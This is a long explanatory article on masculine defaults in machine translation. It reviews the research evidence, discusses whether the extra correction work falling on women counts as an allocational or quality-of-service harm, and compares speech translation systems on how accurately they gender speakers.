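# Gender gaps in the quality of machine translation and the extra work of correcting masculine defaults

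## How translation systems assign gender to people

Machine translation (MT) is software that turns text or speech in one language into another. It includes dedicated services such as Google Translate and DeepL, as well as general language models like GPT-5 when they are used to translate. Languages differ in how often they require a speaker to specify a person's gender, so an MT system often has to add a gender that the source text doesn't give. It usually uses masculine forms. Researchers call this tendency the masculine default, and it also occurs when the source makes clear that the person is a woman. Anyone who needs the feminine version then has to find and correct the wrong words.

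In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers and found many proposed remedies, none clearly better than the rest. In 105 of those papers, the researchers treated gender as either masculine or feminine, so there is much less evidence about non-binary people.

### Three kinds of language

Linguists commonly sort languages into three groups by how they mark the gender of people. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the groups with one sentence, "He/She is a good friend".

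Turkish and Finnish are genderless languages, which have separate words for a few pairs like "sister" and "brother" but hardly any other gender marking, even in their pronouns. The Turkish sentence "O iyi bir arkadaş" can mean either "She is a good friend" or "He is a good friend".

English and Danish are notional-gender languages. They have the word pairs and also gendered pronouns, while most nouns and adjectives keep one form for everybody. In the English sentence only "he" or "she" varies. (Some linguists call this group "natural gender" languages. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, keep that label but report the objection to it, which is that English pronouns follow cultural ideas about sex and gender and not simply biology.)

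In grammatical-gender languages like Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, such as masculine or feminine, and the words around it have to agree with it. The class is arbitrary for objects (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French), but for people it normally follows the person's gender. In Spanish, "He is a good friend" is "Él es un buen amigo" and "She is a good friend" is "Ella es una buena amiga", so four of the five words change with the friend's gender.

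Translation systems can run into difficulty when the target language marks gender more than the source language does. A system translating from Turkish into English has to supply a "he" or a "she". Translating from English into Spanish can be difficult even when the English has no gendered pronoun. "I am a good friend" is the same for every speaker, but the Spanish is "Soy un buen amigo" if a man is speaking and "Soy una buena amiga" if a woman is. The article, adjective and noun all depend on the speaker's gender, which the English sentence doesn't specify. Some Spanish speakers have developed a third set of endings for non-binary people, as in "une buene amigue", but the Spanish language academy has rejected such forms for official use.

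A woman who gets "Soy un buen amigo" back has to change three words to make it feminine, and a woman translating her own biography may have to change many more. Translators call this manual correction of machine output post-editing.

### When the source settles the gender and when it does not

A source text is ambiguous if, read on its own, it does not reveal the gender of the person it mentions, and unambiguous if it contains a cue that does. One test set that Savoldi and colleagues described in 2021, built from TED talks, has both ambiguous sentences, such as "I was born in Mumbai", and unambiguous ones, such as "My mum was born in Mumbai". A French translation has to mark gender in both cases, because "born" is *né* for a man and *née* for a woman.

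Under the annotation rules of Rescigno and colleagues, a human reader labels each mention of a person in the English text as feminine, masculine or ambiguous. Words like "I", "you" and "parent" count as ambiguous unless something else in the text shows the person's gender. Most proper names also count as ambiguous, because naming habits vary between cultures and a name doesn't reliably indicate a person's pronouns. Andrea, for example, is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. The rules make an exception for well-known public figures whose gender a reader can look up.

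Whether the source specifies a person's gender determines what counts as a mistake. If the source says "my mum", a masculine *né* describing her is wrong. "I am a good friend" has two correct Spanish translations, one masculine and one feminine, but only the feminine one is true of a woman who typed it. If the system gives her the masculine one, she will see an error that someone checking the output against the source would not. The number of possible translations also multiplies with the number of people. "The professor helped the kid", another example from the 2025 review, has four Spanish versions even with only masculine and feminine forms, because the genders of the professor and the kid vary independently.

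When the source text doesn't specify a person's gender, translation systems may default to the masculine or follow occupational stereotypes, choosing the gender people associate with the job, such as a man for an engineer and a woman for a nurse. In February 2025, Savoldi and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate two Finnish sentences with the same genderless pronoun, *hän*. The systems produced "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." A pure masculine default would have produced "he" twice. Examples with nurses are more informative than those with doctors or engineers, where the default and the stereotype lead to the same output.

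Another small test in the same review helps distinguish a masculine default from the assumption that every couple is a man and a woman. The researchers had four systems translate "The girl met with her partner" and "The boy met with his partner" into Italian, German and French. A system that relied only on the assumption about couples would give the girl a male partner and the boy a female one. The girl's partner was masculine in all twelve translations, but so was the boy's in ten of twelve. The researchers suggest that the masculine default may be overriding the assumption about couples. The test is weak evidence because it used only one pair of sentences, in August 2024, but that assumption alone cannot explain the result.

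Either tendency can also override an explicit gender cue in the sentence. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, show two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. A housekeeper referred to as "he" in the English became *la governante*, a woman, and a farmer referred to as "she" became *il contadino*, a man. To test sentences without a gender cue, they also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and ran the sentences through three openly available models. Between 75 and 86 per cent of the job titles with a detectable gender came out masculine.

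### Why the masculine form wins

The gender a system assigns depends partly on the text it learned from. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings and their translations, is widely used to train MT systems. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) matched Europarl sentences to the politicians who spoke them. Women spoke 32 to 33 per cent of the sentences in the ten language pairs in the study, a share that later papers tend to round down to 30. A model that learns French from such material will be trained on more examples of the masculine *heureux* ("happy") than of the feminine *heureuse*.

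The imbalance extends to the people mentioned in texts. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language*, counted the nouns and pronouns for people in four Spanish datasets and found four to six masculine ones for every feminine one. In English translations of the same texts, the ratio was between 1:1 and 3.5:1. Grammar probably explains some of the Spanish surplus, because Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups. *Doctores* can include women, but the study counts it as male. This makes little difference to a model trained on such texts, since the masculine form still appears far more often in them.

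Writers tend to mention gender mainly when the person is a woman, which leaves the plain word "doctor" to mean a man. Savoldi and colleagues cite a search of an English text collection that found 155 cases of "woman doctor", "lady doctor" and similar phrases, compared with 14 of "male doctor".

The way a translation system selects words helps explain why it would choose the masculine almost every time when its data are only two-thirds male. It assigns each candidate translation a probability and searches for the most likely one. Suppose that for "I am a good friend" it gives *amigo* a probability of 0.67 and *amiga* 0.33. If it always takes the more likely form, it will write *amigo* every time. Many systems use beam search, which keeps a handful of the highest-scoring partial translations at each step and discards the rest. According to work that Savoldi and colleagues cite, beam search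 skews output toward the more frequent masculine pronouns, while drawing words at random according to their probabilities does not.

Random drawing would hardly solve the problem, because a woman would get *amiga* only about a third of the time. Training on equal numbers of sentences by men and women would not be enough either, because "I am a good friend" would still not indicate the speaker's gender.

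Many MT systems translate one sentence at a time, so they can miss information about a person's gender that appears in a nearby sentence. If a letter reads "I am Tom's wife. I am a good friend", a human translator knows from "wife" that the friend is a woman. A system that receives only the second sentence uses the most common form.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues labelled every English sentence with the speaker's gender and compared the resulting translation system with an ordinary one. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. For French translations of first-person sentences, the label raised the score by 1.25 points when the speaker was a woman and by 0.66 when the speaker was a man. In one example, a female politician's *heureux* ("happy") became the feminine *heureuse*. In another, a woman's "embarrassed" stayed masculine despite the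 label. Missing context is therefore one cause of these errors, but restoring it did not always overcome the masculine default that the system had learned from its data.

Newer language models can take in far more text at once. According to the 2025 review, a typical older translation model can handle up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro up to two million. The extra context should help with the letter from Tom's wife. It doesn't help with a single line typed into a translation box, or with the ChatGPT examples, where the pronouns for the housekeeper and the farmer were already in the same sentence.

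### How the problem became known

As early as 2004, a manual analysis found that English–German systems had trouble producing the right gender agreement. The problem drew wider attention through the case of Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University. Spanish newspapers had interviewed her in Madrid, and when she ran the text through Google Translate, the English version repeatedly called her "he". Spanish usually leaves out the subject pronoun, so the system had to add one in English, and it added the wrong one even though the text contained several feminine words.

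Schiebinger (2014) told the story in *Nature* and attributed the error to "he" being more common on the web than "she". She had already raised the problem with Google and a group of language-processing experts at a Harvard workshop in the summer of 2012. They listened for about twenty minutes and answered, "We can fix that!" *Machine Translation*, a case study from her Gendered Innovations project, described Google Translate and its competitor Systran as systems that "massively overuse masculine pronouns".

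In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 occupations from United States labour statistics into simple sentences such as "he/she is an engineer" in twelve languages that do not mark gender in such sentences, including Hungarian and Turkish. They then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate. It produced a male pronoun in 58.9 per cent of cases, a female one in 11.8 per cent and a neutral one in 15.9 per cent. They could not extract a pronoun from the rest. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the female share was only 4.2 per cent.

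Men do most of the work in many of these jobs, so Prates and colleagues did not ask for an even split. They asked only that the output be no more lopsided than the workforce. Women's average share across the occupations was 35.9 per cent, about three times the share of female pronouns in the translations. American job figures are an odd standard for sentences in Yoruba or Hungarian, and results varied a lot by language, with female pronouns making up about a third of the output from Finnish and almost none from Japanese. Still, the overall gap is too wide to be explained by the use of American figures, and it is roughly what one would expect from systems that keep choosing the likelier form.

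In December 2018, Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and for phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018), the company's own account of the change, acknowledged that the service had been translating the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as masculine and the same sentence about a nurse as feminine. The change did not cover full English sentences translated into Spanish, such as "I am a good friend."

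A later test by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, showed the limits of that change. Google Translate gave both French forms for "developer" on its own, but only the masculine *le développeur* for "the developer", even in "the developer is a woman". Of the 440 translations tested, 182 were wrong, and the great majority of the errors turned feminine forms into masculine ones. The service has changed a good deal since, but *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) found that Google Translate and other current systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, still leaned systematically toward masculine forms when translating job titles from Basque.

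## When unequal translation quality counts as a harm

When ChatGPT translated the farmer in a test sentence as a man, nobody was worse off, because the farmer was fictional. But a woman who translates her own biography with the same system has to correct any masculine forms that are wrong before she can use it. Researchers disagree about what kind of harm this is, and there is some doubt about whether it is a harm at all.

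### Three kinds of harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from work in 2017 by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, with Solon Barocas, Hanna Wallach and Aaron Shapiro. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2018), Crawford said they had reviewed the computer science papers on bias and found them mainly concerned with decisions about things like jobs, bail and credit. The group called the harm in such cases allocative, though many later authors write "allocational". In a conference speech reported in Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford said a system causes this harm when it "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". One of her examples was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women.

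Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed. Crawford's examples included Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. She argued that such portrayals are harmful even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of them, although they can lead to such losses. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney had found that searching for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks, and an employer who sees those advertisements may reject an applicant.

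In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues split representational harm in translation into under-representation and stereotyping. A system under-represents women if it translates most of the women in a text as men, and it under-represents non-binary people if it has no forms for them. It stereotypes if it translates teachers as women and lecturers as men.

A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, credit the term to Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper on a toolkit for checking AI systems for unfairness. The white paper gives the example of a face recognition system that often fails for people with particular skin tones. The idea is probably older than the toolkit. Lecture slides by the linguist Emily Bender list "quality of service" in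 a taxonomy that she credits to 2017 work by Barocas, Crawford and their colleagues, including Wallach, who also helped write the white paper.

The white paper also gives an example from translation, in which a system turns the genderless Turkish sentence "O bir hemşire" into "She is a nurse". Microsoft lists this under stereotyping but notes that one system can cause several kinds of harm at once.

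### The woman who translates her biography

The main argument that masculine defaults harm people who use machine translation (MT) appears in a 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues. A woman who uses MT to translate her biography has to spend extra time and energy correcting masculine forms. The researchers regard MT as a resource because the general public uses it, and they class her extra work as an allocational harm because she gets less benefit from that resource. They warn that developers who ignore such gaps may build systems that keep some groups from fully benefiting from the technology.

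They make this case in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The general public uses MT, so MT is a resource.
2. A translation is worth less to a user the more work she has to do to make it usable.
3. Masculine defaults put more of this work on people who need feminine texts.
4. A systematic difference of this kind is unfair if it doesn't come from the users' own choices.

The third premise is a well-supported factual claim. In *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024), people corrected the same machine translations into both genders, and the feminine versions took about twice as long. The other three premises are more open to dispute.

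### Does a free service owe anyone equal quality?

Wide use alone doesn't make machine translation a resource that anyone allocates. Bender describes allocational harm as the unfair allocation of "finite resources", which suits mortgages, since a bank has only so much money to lend. A good translation for a man leaves no less for a woman. But scarcity matters mostly as an excuse. A bank can say that it didn't have enough money to lend to everyone, but a translation company can't blame a shortage for giving women worse translations. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on testing language models, defines allocational harm as the inequitable distribution of "resources, opportunities, or services". Machine translation is a service, so it doesn't need to be scarce to fall under that definition.

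It is harder to explain how the woman has less of the resource than the man, since both can open the same web page and paste in the same amount of text. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) applies a debate from political philosophy between resourcists, who judge fairness by what people have, and defenders of the capability approach, who judge it by what people can do with what they have. The second group looks at use because the same bicycle is worth a lot to one person and nothing to someone who can't ride. The paper sides with them on this point, arguing that receiving more technological artefacts doesn't necessarily make a person better off. By a resourcist count, Google Translate gives the woman and the man the same thing. The biography argument therefore needs something like the capability view, and it depends mostly on its second premise.

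A company can have a duty not to offer women worse machine translation than men, even when the service is free, as it is for many users. This duty doesn't depend on having to offer the service at all. If the company closed it tomorrow, it would be hard to show that it had wronged its users. Similarly, a museum doesn't have to lend out free audio guides, but if it does, women could reasonably object to being given guides that leave out every third room.

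Microsoft (2022) accepted a similar duty in its *Responsible AI Standard*, its internal rules for product teams. Teams must aim for similar quality of service across demographic groups wherever the company can remedy a difference "by building the system differently". The rule makes no exception for free products. A company's own rules can't prove that it has a moral duty, but they make it harder for other developers to say that equal quality is too much to ask. Paid translation is a simpler case, because a woman and a man who pay the same subscription can expect the same product.

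### When a few corrections amount to a harm

A woman can correct "Soy un buen amigo" to "Soy una buena amiga" in a few seconds. Software causes people bigger nuisances every day, and it would be strange to call each of them a harm.

Adding up small losses of time is easier to defend when they all fall on one person. A woman who writes in a foreign language for her job makes the same sort of correction every day, while the man at the next desk doesn't have to. If a million women lose five seconds each, the total is about 58 days, but no single person bears that loss, and philosophers disagree about whether tiny losses to many different people can add up to a serious one. In its white paper, Microsoft makes a similar point about repeated harms from unfair AI systems in general, saying that the cumulative effect of fairly minor harms can be "extremely burdensome" or make people feel singled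 out.

Work is an imperfect measure of what a user loses, which is another weakness of the second premise. Someone who only wants the gist of a news article won't correct the translation, and a wrong adjective ending hardly matters to her. A woman who can't read Spanish won't correct her Spanish biography either, because she can't see what is wrong with it, and she may send an employer a biography that describes her as a man. Savoldi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that such errors can go unnoticed and spread, and that people who know less of the language may need a dictionary or other help to fix them. The premise is true of users who need a polished text and know enough of the language to produce one, but editing time doesn't capture most of the harm to the woman who can't read Spanish.

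### Better off than without translation, worse off than men

Suppose, to use invented figures, that translating a biography by hand takes an hour. With MT, a man needs ten minutes to correct the result and a woman needs twenty. Both save time compared with having no MT, but he saves fifty minutes and she saves forty.

On a common philosophical account, to harm someone is to leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If she would otherwise have had no MT, the system leaves her better off. In 2024, Savoldi and colleagues described allocational harm as differential access to material benefits that makes a group or individual "worse-off". They don't specify worse off than what, though "differential" suggests a comparison with other people.

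Comparing her situation with a world without MT has some appeal as long as she is free to refuse MT. If the corrections ever took more than an hour, she could translate by hand instead, so having the option could not leave her worse off. But an employer may insist that she use MT, or a website may translate her profile without asking. The comparison is also less reassuring once everyone else uses MT. If clients come to expect the speed that men can manage, a woman who saves forty minutes may still lose work to a man who saves fifty.

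It would also excuse too much. A bank that charged women twice the interest it charged men might still leave its female customers better off than with no loan, but hardly anyone would call that fair.

The service men get can't be the only baseline either. A developer could close the gap by making the system worse for men until they also needed twenty minutes. Women would gain nothing from this, except perhaps relative to their competitors, and it would be odd to call that repairing a harm. In its 2022 standard, Microsoft tells teams to set a maximum performance difference between groups and to document any minimum level the system must reach for all of them. A high enough minimum would rule out closing the gap this way.

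I think the most useful comparison is with a better system that the developer could reasonably have built.

 

Microsoft's condition that the company be able to remedy the difference comes close to this. If another design would cut her corrections to ten minutes without adding to his, she loses ten minutes unnecessarily under the present one. That loss is a harm even on the common philosophical account, and preventing it wouldn't require making anything worse for men. If no such design were possible, she would still get a worse service than he does, but it would be harder to blame the developer.

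### Which differences are unfair

Savoldi and colleagues took their definition of bias from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. Timing people as they correct translations can show that a difference is systematic, but not that it is unfair, and the definition requires both.

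Many traits that people don't choose affect how well a translation turns out. A man with a long, unusual surname may have to correct it every time, and few people would consider that unjust. Gender is more serious because it already affects people's pay, status and opportunities. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that in a just world, factors like gender and race would be irrelevant to who gets power and resources. A service that gives women more work adds a little to a disadvantage they already have, while the man with the long surname probably has no such disadvantage.

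Some differences also have a good justification. Microsoft lets its teams document "justifiable factors" behind a gap, such as background noise in speech recognition, and a developer might offer the greater frequency of masculine forms as another. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible if it is limited to differences that follow an existing social disadvantage and that the developer can't justify.

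The exception for users' own choices raises a further problem. Some writers use feminine forms for people in general, to avoid treating the masculine as the norm, and Savoldi and colleagues point out that they face the same extra editing. Under the fourth premise, a man who writes this way has no complaint because he chose to, even if he makes the same corrections as a woman describing herself. She could also avoid the editing by leaving *amigo* as it is, but she would then have to misdescribe herself, which a man describing himself doesn't have to do.

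### Disagreement over the label

Savoldi and colleagues say that a representational harm can directly imply an allocational one, because the masculine forms that misrepresent a woman also make the service less efficient for her. Fairlearn's user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, treats quality of service as a separate harm that can occur "even if no opportunities, resources, or information are extended or withheld". In *Fairness-related harms in AI systems*, Wallach and Dudík reserve the term allocation harm for cases that can seriously affect people's lives, often in fields like employment and health care.

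Other papers classify these harms differently. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists "disparate system performance" as a representational harm. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) describes a chain in which representational harms can make a system perform worse for some groups, which then leads to allocational harm. The biography fits this chain quite well. The system portrays the woman as a man, she has to spend time correcting the translation, and she could miss out on a job because of the delay.

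Shelby and colleagues, who reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, also keep quality of service separate, and they divide it into three parts:

- Alienation is the annoyance, disappointment or anger people feel when a technology doesn't recognise who they are.
- Increased labour is the extra effort that members of some groups need to make a system work as well for them as it does for others.
- Service or benefit loss is the partial or total loss of what the system was supposed to offer.

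Several of their examples come from speech recognition. In one study they cite, the systems got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In another, users described changing how they spoke to be understood. A woman translating her biography could similarly add "as a woman" to the English to give the system a cue. She may also be annoyed to read about herself as a man, and MT saves her less time than it would save a man, so all three parts apply to her. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) uses the same division.

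The label given to a harm can determine which rules apply. Microsoft's rule on allocation covers only systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. A general translation service would normally fall outside it. The company's quality-of-service rule doesn't have this restriction, and it requires teams to set a maximum gap between groups and to tell customers about gaps that may exceed it. A third rule, on stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs, requires teams to evaluate the risk but not to set a maximum gap. Under these rules, the "allocational" label would do the least for the woman with the biography, even though it may sound like the most serious of the three.

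The label also affects what researchers measure. Fairlearn associates allocation harms with a test called demographic parity, which requires that a system's output not depend statistically on a person's group. In symbols, E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X)] for every group *a*, where *h(X)* is the output for a person with features *X*, *A* is the person's group and E is the average. For loans, this means approving the same share of women and men. For the gender of a translation, the test perversely passes a system that writes *amigo* for everybody. If *h* is 1 for masculine output and 0 for feminine output, the average is 1 for both women and men.

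For quality-of-service harms, the guide suggests bounded group loss, which requires the average loss in every group to stay at or below a fixed limit: E[loss | A = a] ≤ ζ. If the loss is the number of words to correct in "Soy un buen amigo", it is 0 for men and 3 for women. The system would fail the test with a limit of 2 but pass with a limit of 4, because the test caps each group's loss and ignores the difference between groups.

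*Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of work on bias in language technology, found that papers often conflated allocational and representational harms when explaining their motivation. About a third gave no apparent ethical reason for the work. The machine translation papers it covered used different conceptions of "bias" and so proposed different techniques.

### Hard cases

If a system picked *amigo* or *amiga* at random, women and men would each have three words to correct half the time, or one and a half on average. With equal numbers of women and men using the system, their total corrections would be the same as if it always wrote *amigo*. Both could still complain about the system's quality, but women would no longer get worse service than men. Non-binary people who use neither form would still have to correct every sentence.

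The case is less straightforward when MT serves all speakers of a language badly. If women and men both have to rewrite nearly all of a translation, the gap between them may be small, and a test that compared only women with men would make the system look fair. The more important comparison is with speakers of better-served languages. Few people choose their first language, so the fourth premise seems to give these speakers a complaint too. The developer has a better excuse here, because there may be very little text to train on. The standard in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* is performance that is "equal, or justifiably different" across groups, and a real shortage of data could justify a difference for a time. The excuse is weaker if the developer could collect more data. It is also a poor excuse for masculine defaults in Spanish, where masculine forms outnumber feminine ones but there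 is plenty of text containing both.

An error can also be flattering and create no extra work. Suppose an English reference calls a nurse "competent" and the translation calls her "devoted". She likes the new word and leaves it in, and it may even help her get the job. But if the system used "devoted" for female nurses and "competent" for male nurses, it would be repeating a stereotype. Fairlearn's guide counts nominally positive stereotypes as a problem because they create expectations based on outward characteristics instead of treating people as individuals. Corvi and colleagues also include stereotypes that glorify a group, and give benevolent sexism as an example.

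The same applies to a male doctor whose Finnish biography is translated with "he" throughout. The pronoun is right, so he has nothing to correct, although the system may have chosen it only because he is a doctor. Corvi and colleagues hold that a representational harm occurs as soon as a system produces an output that entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, whether or not a reader feels hurt by it. It is hard to believe that one accurate sentence about one doctor entrenches such a hierarchy, but much more plausible that a pattern repeated across millions of translations does, even if each man described would have approved his own translation.

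## Whose service is worse: the user, the speaker or the person described

A woman who uses machine translation on her own biography is the user, the writer of the source text and the person described. Often these are different people, so "worse quality for women" can mean that machine translation works less well for women who use it, for women who speak or write the source, or for texts that describe women.

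Most tests of masculine defaults compare translation quality by the gender of the person described. Prates and colleagues put occupations through Google Translate, and Murillo and colleagues tested job titles from Basque. Both looked at how a system described an imaginary engineer or nurse, regardless of who was using the system. Vanmassenhove and colleagues compared quality by the speaker's gender, using sentences spoken by female and male politicians.

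Post-editing experiments come closest to measuring quality by user, because researchers time people as they correct translations. But in their 2024 experiment, Savoldi and colleagues compared feminine and masculine versions of the same texts rather than groups of users. If a man corrected a translation into the feminine, his time counted towards the feminine total.

### When the roles belong to different people

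Suppose a man translates a female colleague's CV into Spanish for a joint funding application, and the system describes her in masculine forms. The extra work of correcting them falls on him, but she is harmed by any he misses, because the funder will read about her as "un investigador".

A woman translating the biographies of an all-male board has no extra correcting to do, because the masculine default is right for her text. She would finish as quickly as a man, so a test that compared users by gender on this task alone would find no gap.

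A writer who uses feminine forms for people in general wants "readers" translated into Spanish as *lectoras*, but the system will probably write *lectores*, which the writer then has to correct. A researcher couldn't predict this correction from the gender of the people in the text, because "readers" doesn't specify one, and would have to know which form the writer wanted.

A reader who never sees the source may not notice an error. An employer might read a female applicant's English profile in automatic Spanish translation and, because nothing looks wrong, take her for a man. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to this reader's situation than timing corrections does. Annotators checked Hindi translations of English sentences that state a person's gender, and they passed a translation, however fluent, only if someone reading the Hindi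 could recover that gender. But the annotators could see the English, while the employer can't tell that anything is missing. Male and female employers would be equally misinformed, and the applicant would bear most of the consequences.

### From a gap between texts to a gap between users

A gap between texts becomes a gap between users only if women and men translate different texts. Suppose that a text needing feminine forms takes *F* minutes to correct and one needing masculine forms takes *M* minutes, whoever does it. If a share *w* of women's texts need feminine forms, a woman spends *wF + (1 − w)M* minutes on an average text. For men, with a share *m*, the average is *mF + (1 − m)M*. The difference between them is

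(*w* − *m*) × (*F* − *M*).

With the invented figures from the biography example, *F* is twenty minutes and *M* is ten. If everyone translates only their own biography, *w* is 1 and *m* is 0, and women spend ten minutes more per text than men. If 60 per cent of women's texts and 40 per cent of men's need feminine forms, the gap shrinks to two minutes. If women and men translate the same mix of texts, the gap is zero, no matter how badly the system handles feminine forms.

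The 2024 experiment by Savoldi and colleagues, with 88 participants, estimates *F* − *M* but not *w* or *m*. It found that feminine versions took about twice as long to correct. This would mean that women spend twice as long correcting translations only if all the texts women needed were feminine and all the texts men needed were masculine.

To estimate the real gap, researchers would need a sample of users who had stated their gender, with a record of how many texts each user translated, which gender forms those texts required, and whether the user corrected the output. The number of texts matters because the formula gives only an average. Women who do most of the translating in an office could also do most of the correcting, even if *w* equals *m*.

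A translation company has some of this information, but it can't tell from its logs whether a woman or a man typed "I am a good friend", or which Spanish version the person wanted. Researchers could find out with a diary study in which volunteers note for a few weeks whom each text was about. Even a survey asking people about the last text they translated would give a rough value for *w* − *m*. I suspect it is positive, since people often translate things about themselves, but well below 1.

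### Why speaking in the first person forces a choice

People who talk about themselves need forms for their own gender, so first-person speech is close to the case where *w* is 1 and *m* is 0. In Hindi, Italian and Spanish, a translator often has to choose a gender for someone who says "I". In Hindi, a man says *gaya* for "I went" and a woman says *gayi* (Free Press Journal, *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias*, 2026). In Italian, "I have become a student" needs *diventato* for a man and *diventata* for a woman (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, 2025). In Arabic the listener's gender can matter too, as *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic* (2018) noted.

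A speaker's voice offers a clue to their gender that text lacks, but many speech translation systems discard it. In a cascade system, one program transcribes the English and a second translates the transcript, so the second program never receives the voice. A direct system translates from the sound and could in principle use the voice.

Two groups have measured how often direct systems give speakers the right gender. Both used MuST-SHE, the test set built from TED talks, with sentences like "I was born in Mumbai". They calculated the share of words referring to the speaker that were in the correct gender, ignoring words that the system had translated in some other way. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) tested Seamless, ZeroSwot and an older research model, and its figures below are averages for French,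 Italian and Spanish. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures for Canary and Microsoft's system, which cover Spanish only.

| System | Correct for women (%) | Correct for men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seamless (Meta) | 14 | 90 |
| ZeroSwot | 51 | 75 |
| Older research model | 79 | 92 |
| Canary (Nvidia) | 11 | 98 |
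| Microsoft, before retraining | 10 | 99 |
| Microsoft, after retraining | 87 | 97 |

A woman using Seamless would have to correct about six of every seven such words, and a man about one in ten. ZeroSwot and Seamless translate better overall than the older model, but their higher quality didn't bring better treatment of women.

Fucci and colleagues think the newer designs lose information about the speaker's voice during processing. Seamless and ZeroSwot use a component called an adapter to connect a speech encoder, which turns sound into numbers, to a text translation model. The researchers trained a small classifier to guess the speaker's gender from those numbers. For the older model it scored 95 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. For ZeroSwot it scored 90 before the adapter but only 61 after it, and for Seamless it scored 54 after the adapter. The better the classifier did,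 the more often the translation had the right gender. The correlation was almost perfect (R² = 0.99), though it is based on only three systems.

The training data can't be the whole explanation either. Conti and colleagues compared two designs trained on the same collection of TED talks. One got 77 to 81 per cent of women's words right, depending on the language, and the other only 39 to 50 per cent. When the researchers removed the sound from the calculation, a strong bias towards masculine forms remained. With the sound restored, the better design could overcome that bias. Of the 197 feminine words it produced in Spanish, 173 appeared more often in the masculine in its training data. It apparently used words like "I" to connect a gendered word to the person speaking, and drew on features across the whole frequency range of the voice more than on pitch.

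Microsoft's system had learned the masculine default from its training data, 75,000 hours of English speech paired with Spanish and Italian translations. Microsoft's own text translation service had produced these translations without access to the voices. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite the translations of 2 million utterances so that the gendered forms matched the speaker's gender, then retrained the system partly on these. Accuracy for women rose from 10 to 87 per cent in Spanish and from 9 to 85 per cent in Italian. Accuracy for men fell by less than two percentage points in either language.

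### Hearing women correctly and translating them correctly

A speech system can also fail a woman earlier, by misrecognising what she said, though the evidence for this is more mixed. According to the literature review in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), most studies find more errors for women, but some find no difference and others find fewer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) cites higher error rates for women in YouTube's captions in 2017, and for men in a small version of OpenAI's Whisper.

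Two tests from 2026 also had mixed results. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026), most systems did better with men, and the largest gap was 17.1 points, for a version of Canary. Scribe v2 showed almost no difference, but unbalanced test data make that result hard to interpret. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) covers systems that transcribe individual speech sounds. Error rates were similar for women and men in three of the four datasets, but in the fourth, one system made significantly more errors with women.

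Speech recognition and gender in translation need separate measurements, because a system can evidently recognise women's speech well and still translate the speakers as men. In the Iberian benchmark, a version of Seamless recognised women's speech slightly better than men's. In the translation test by Fucci and colleagues, Seamless gave women the right gender only 14 per cent of the time. The languages and tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

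*Hearing to Translate* (2025) compared many speech translation systems. On a general test of translation quality, most had only small gaps between female and male speakers. On gender bias, the results for cascades, which transcribe speech before translating it, depended on the language model that did the translating. Google's Gemma 3 produced substantial gaps, while Tower+, a model specialised in translation, produced much smaller ones with the same speech recognition. Better microphones or more recordings of women would therefore do little to reduce the bias that comes from the language model.

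### A correction layer, and the trouble with guessing from the voice

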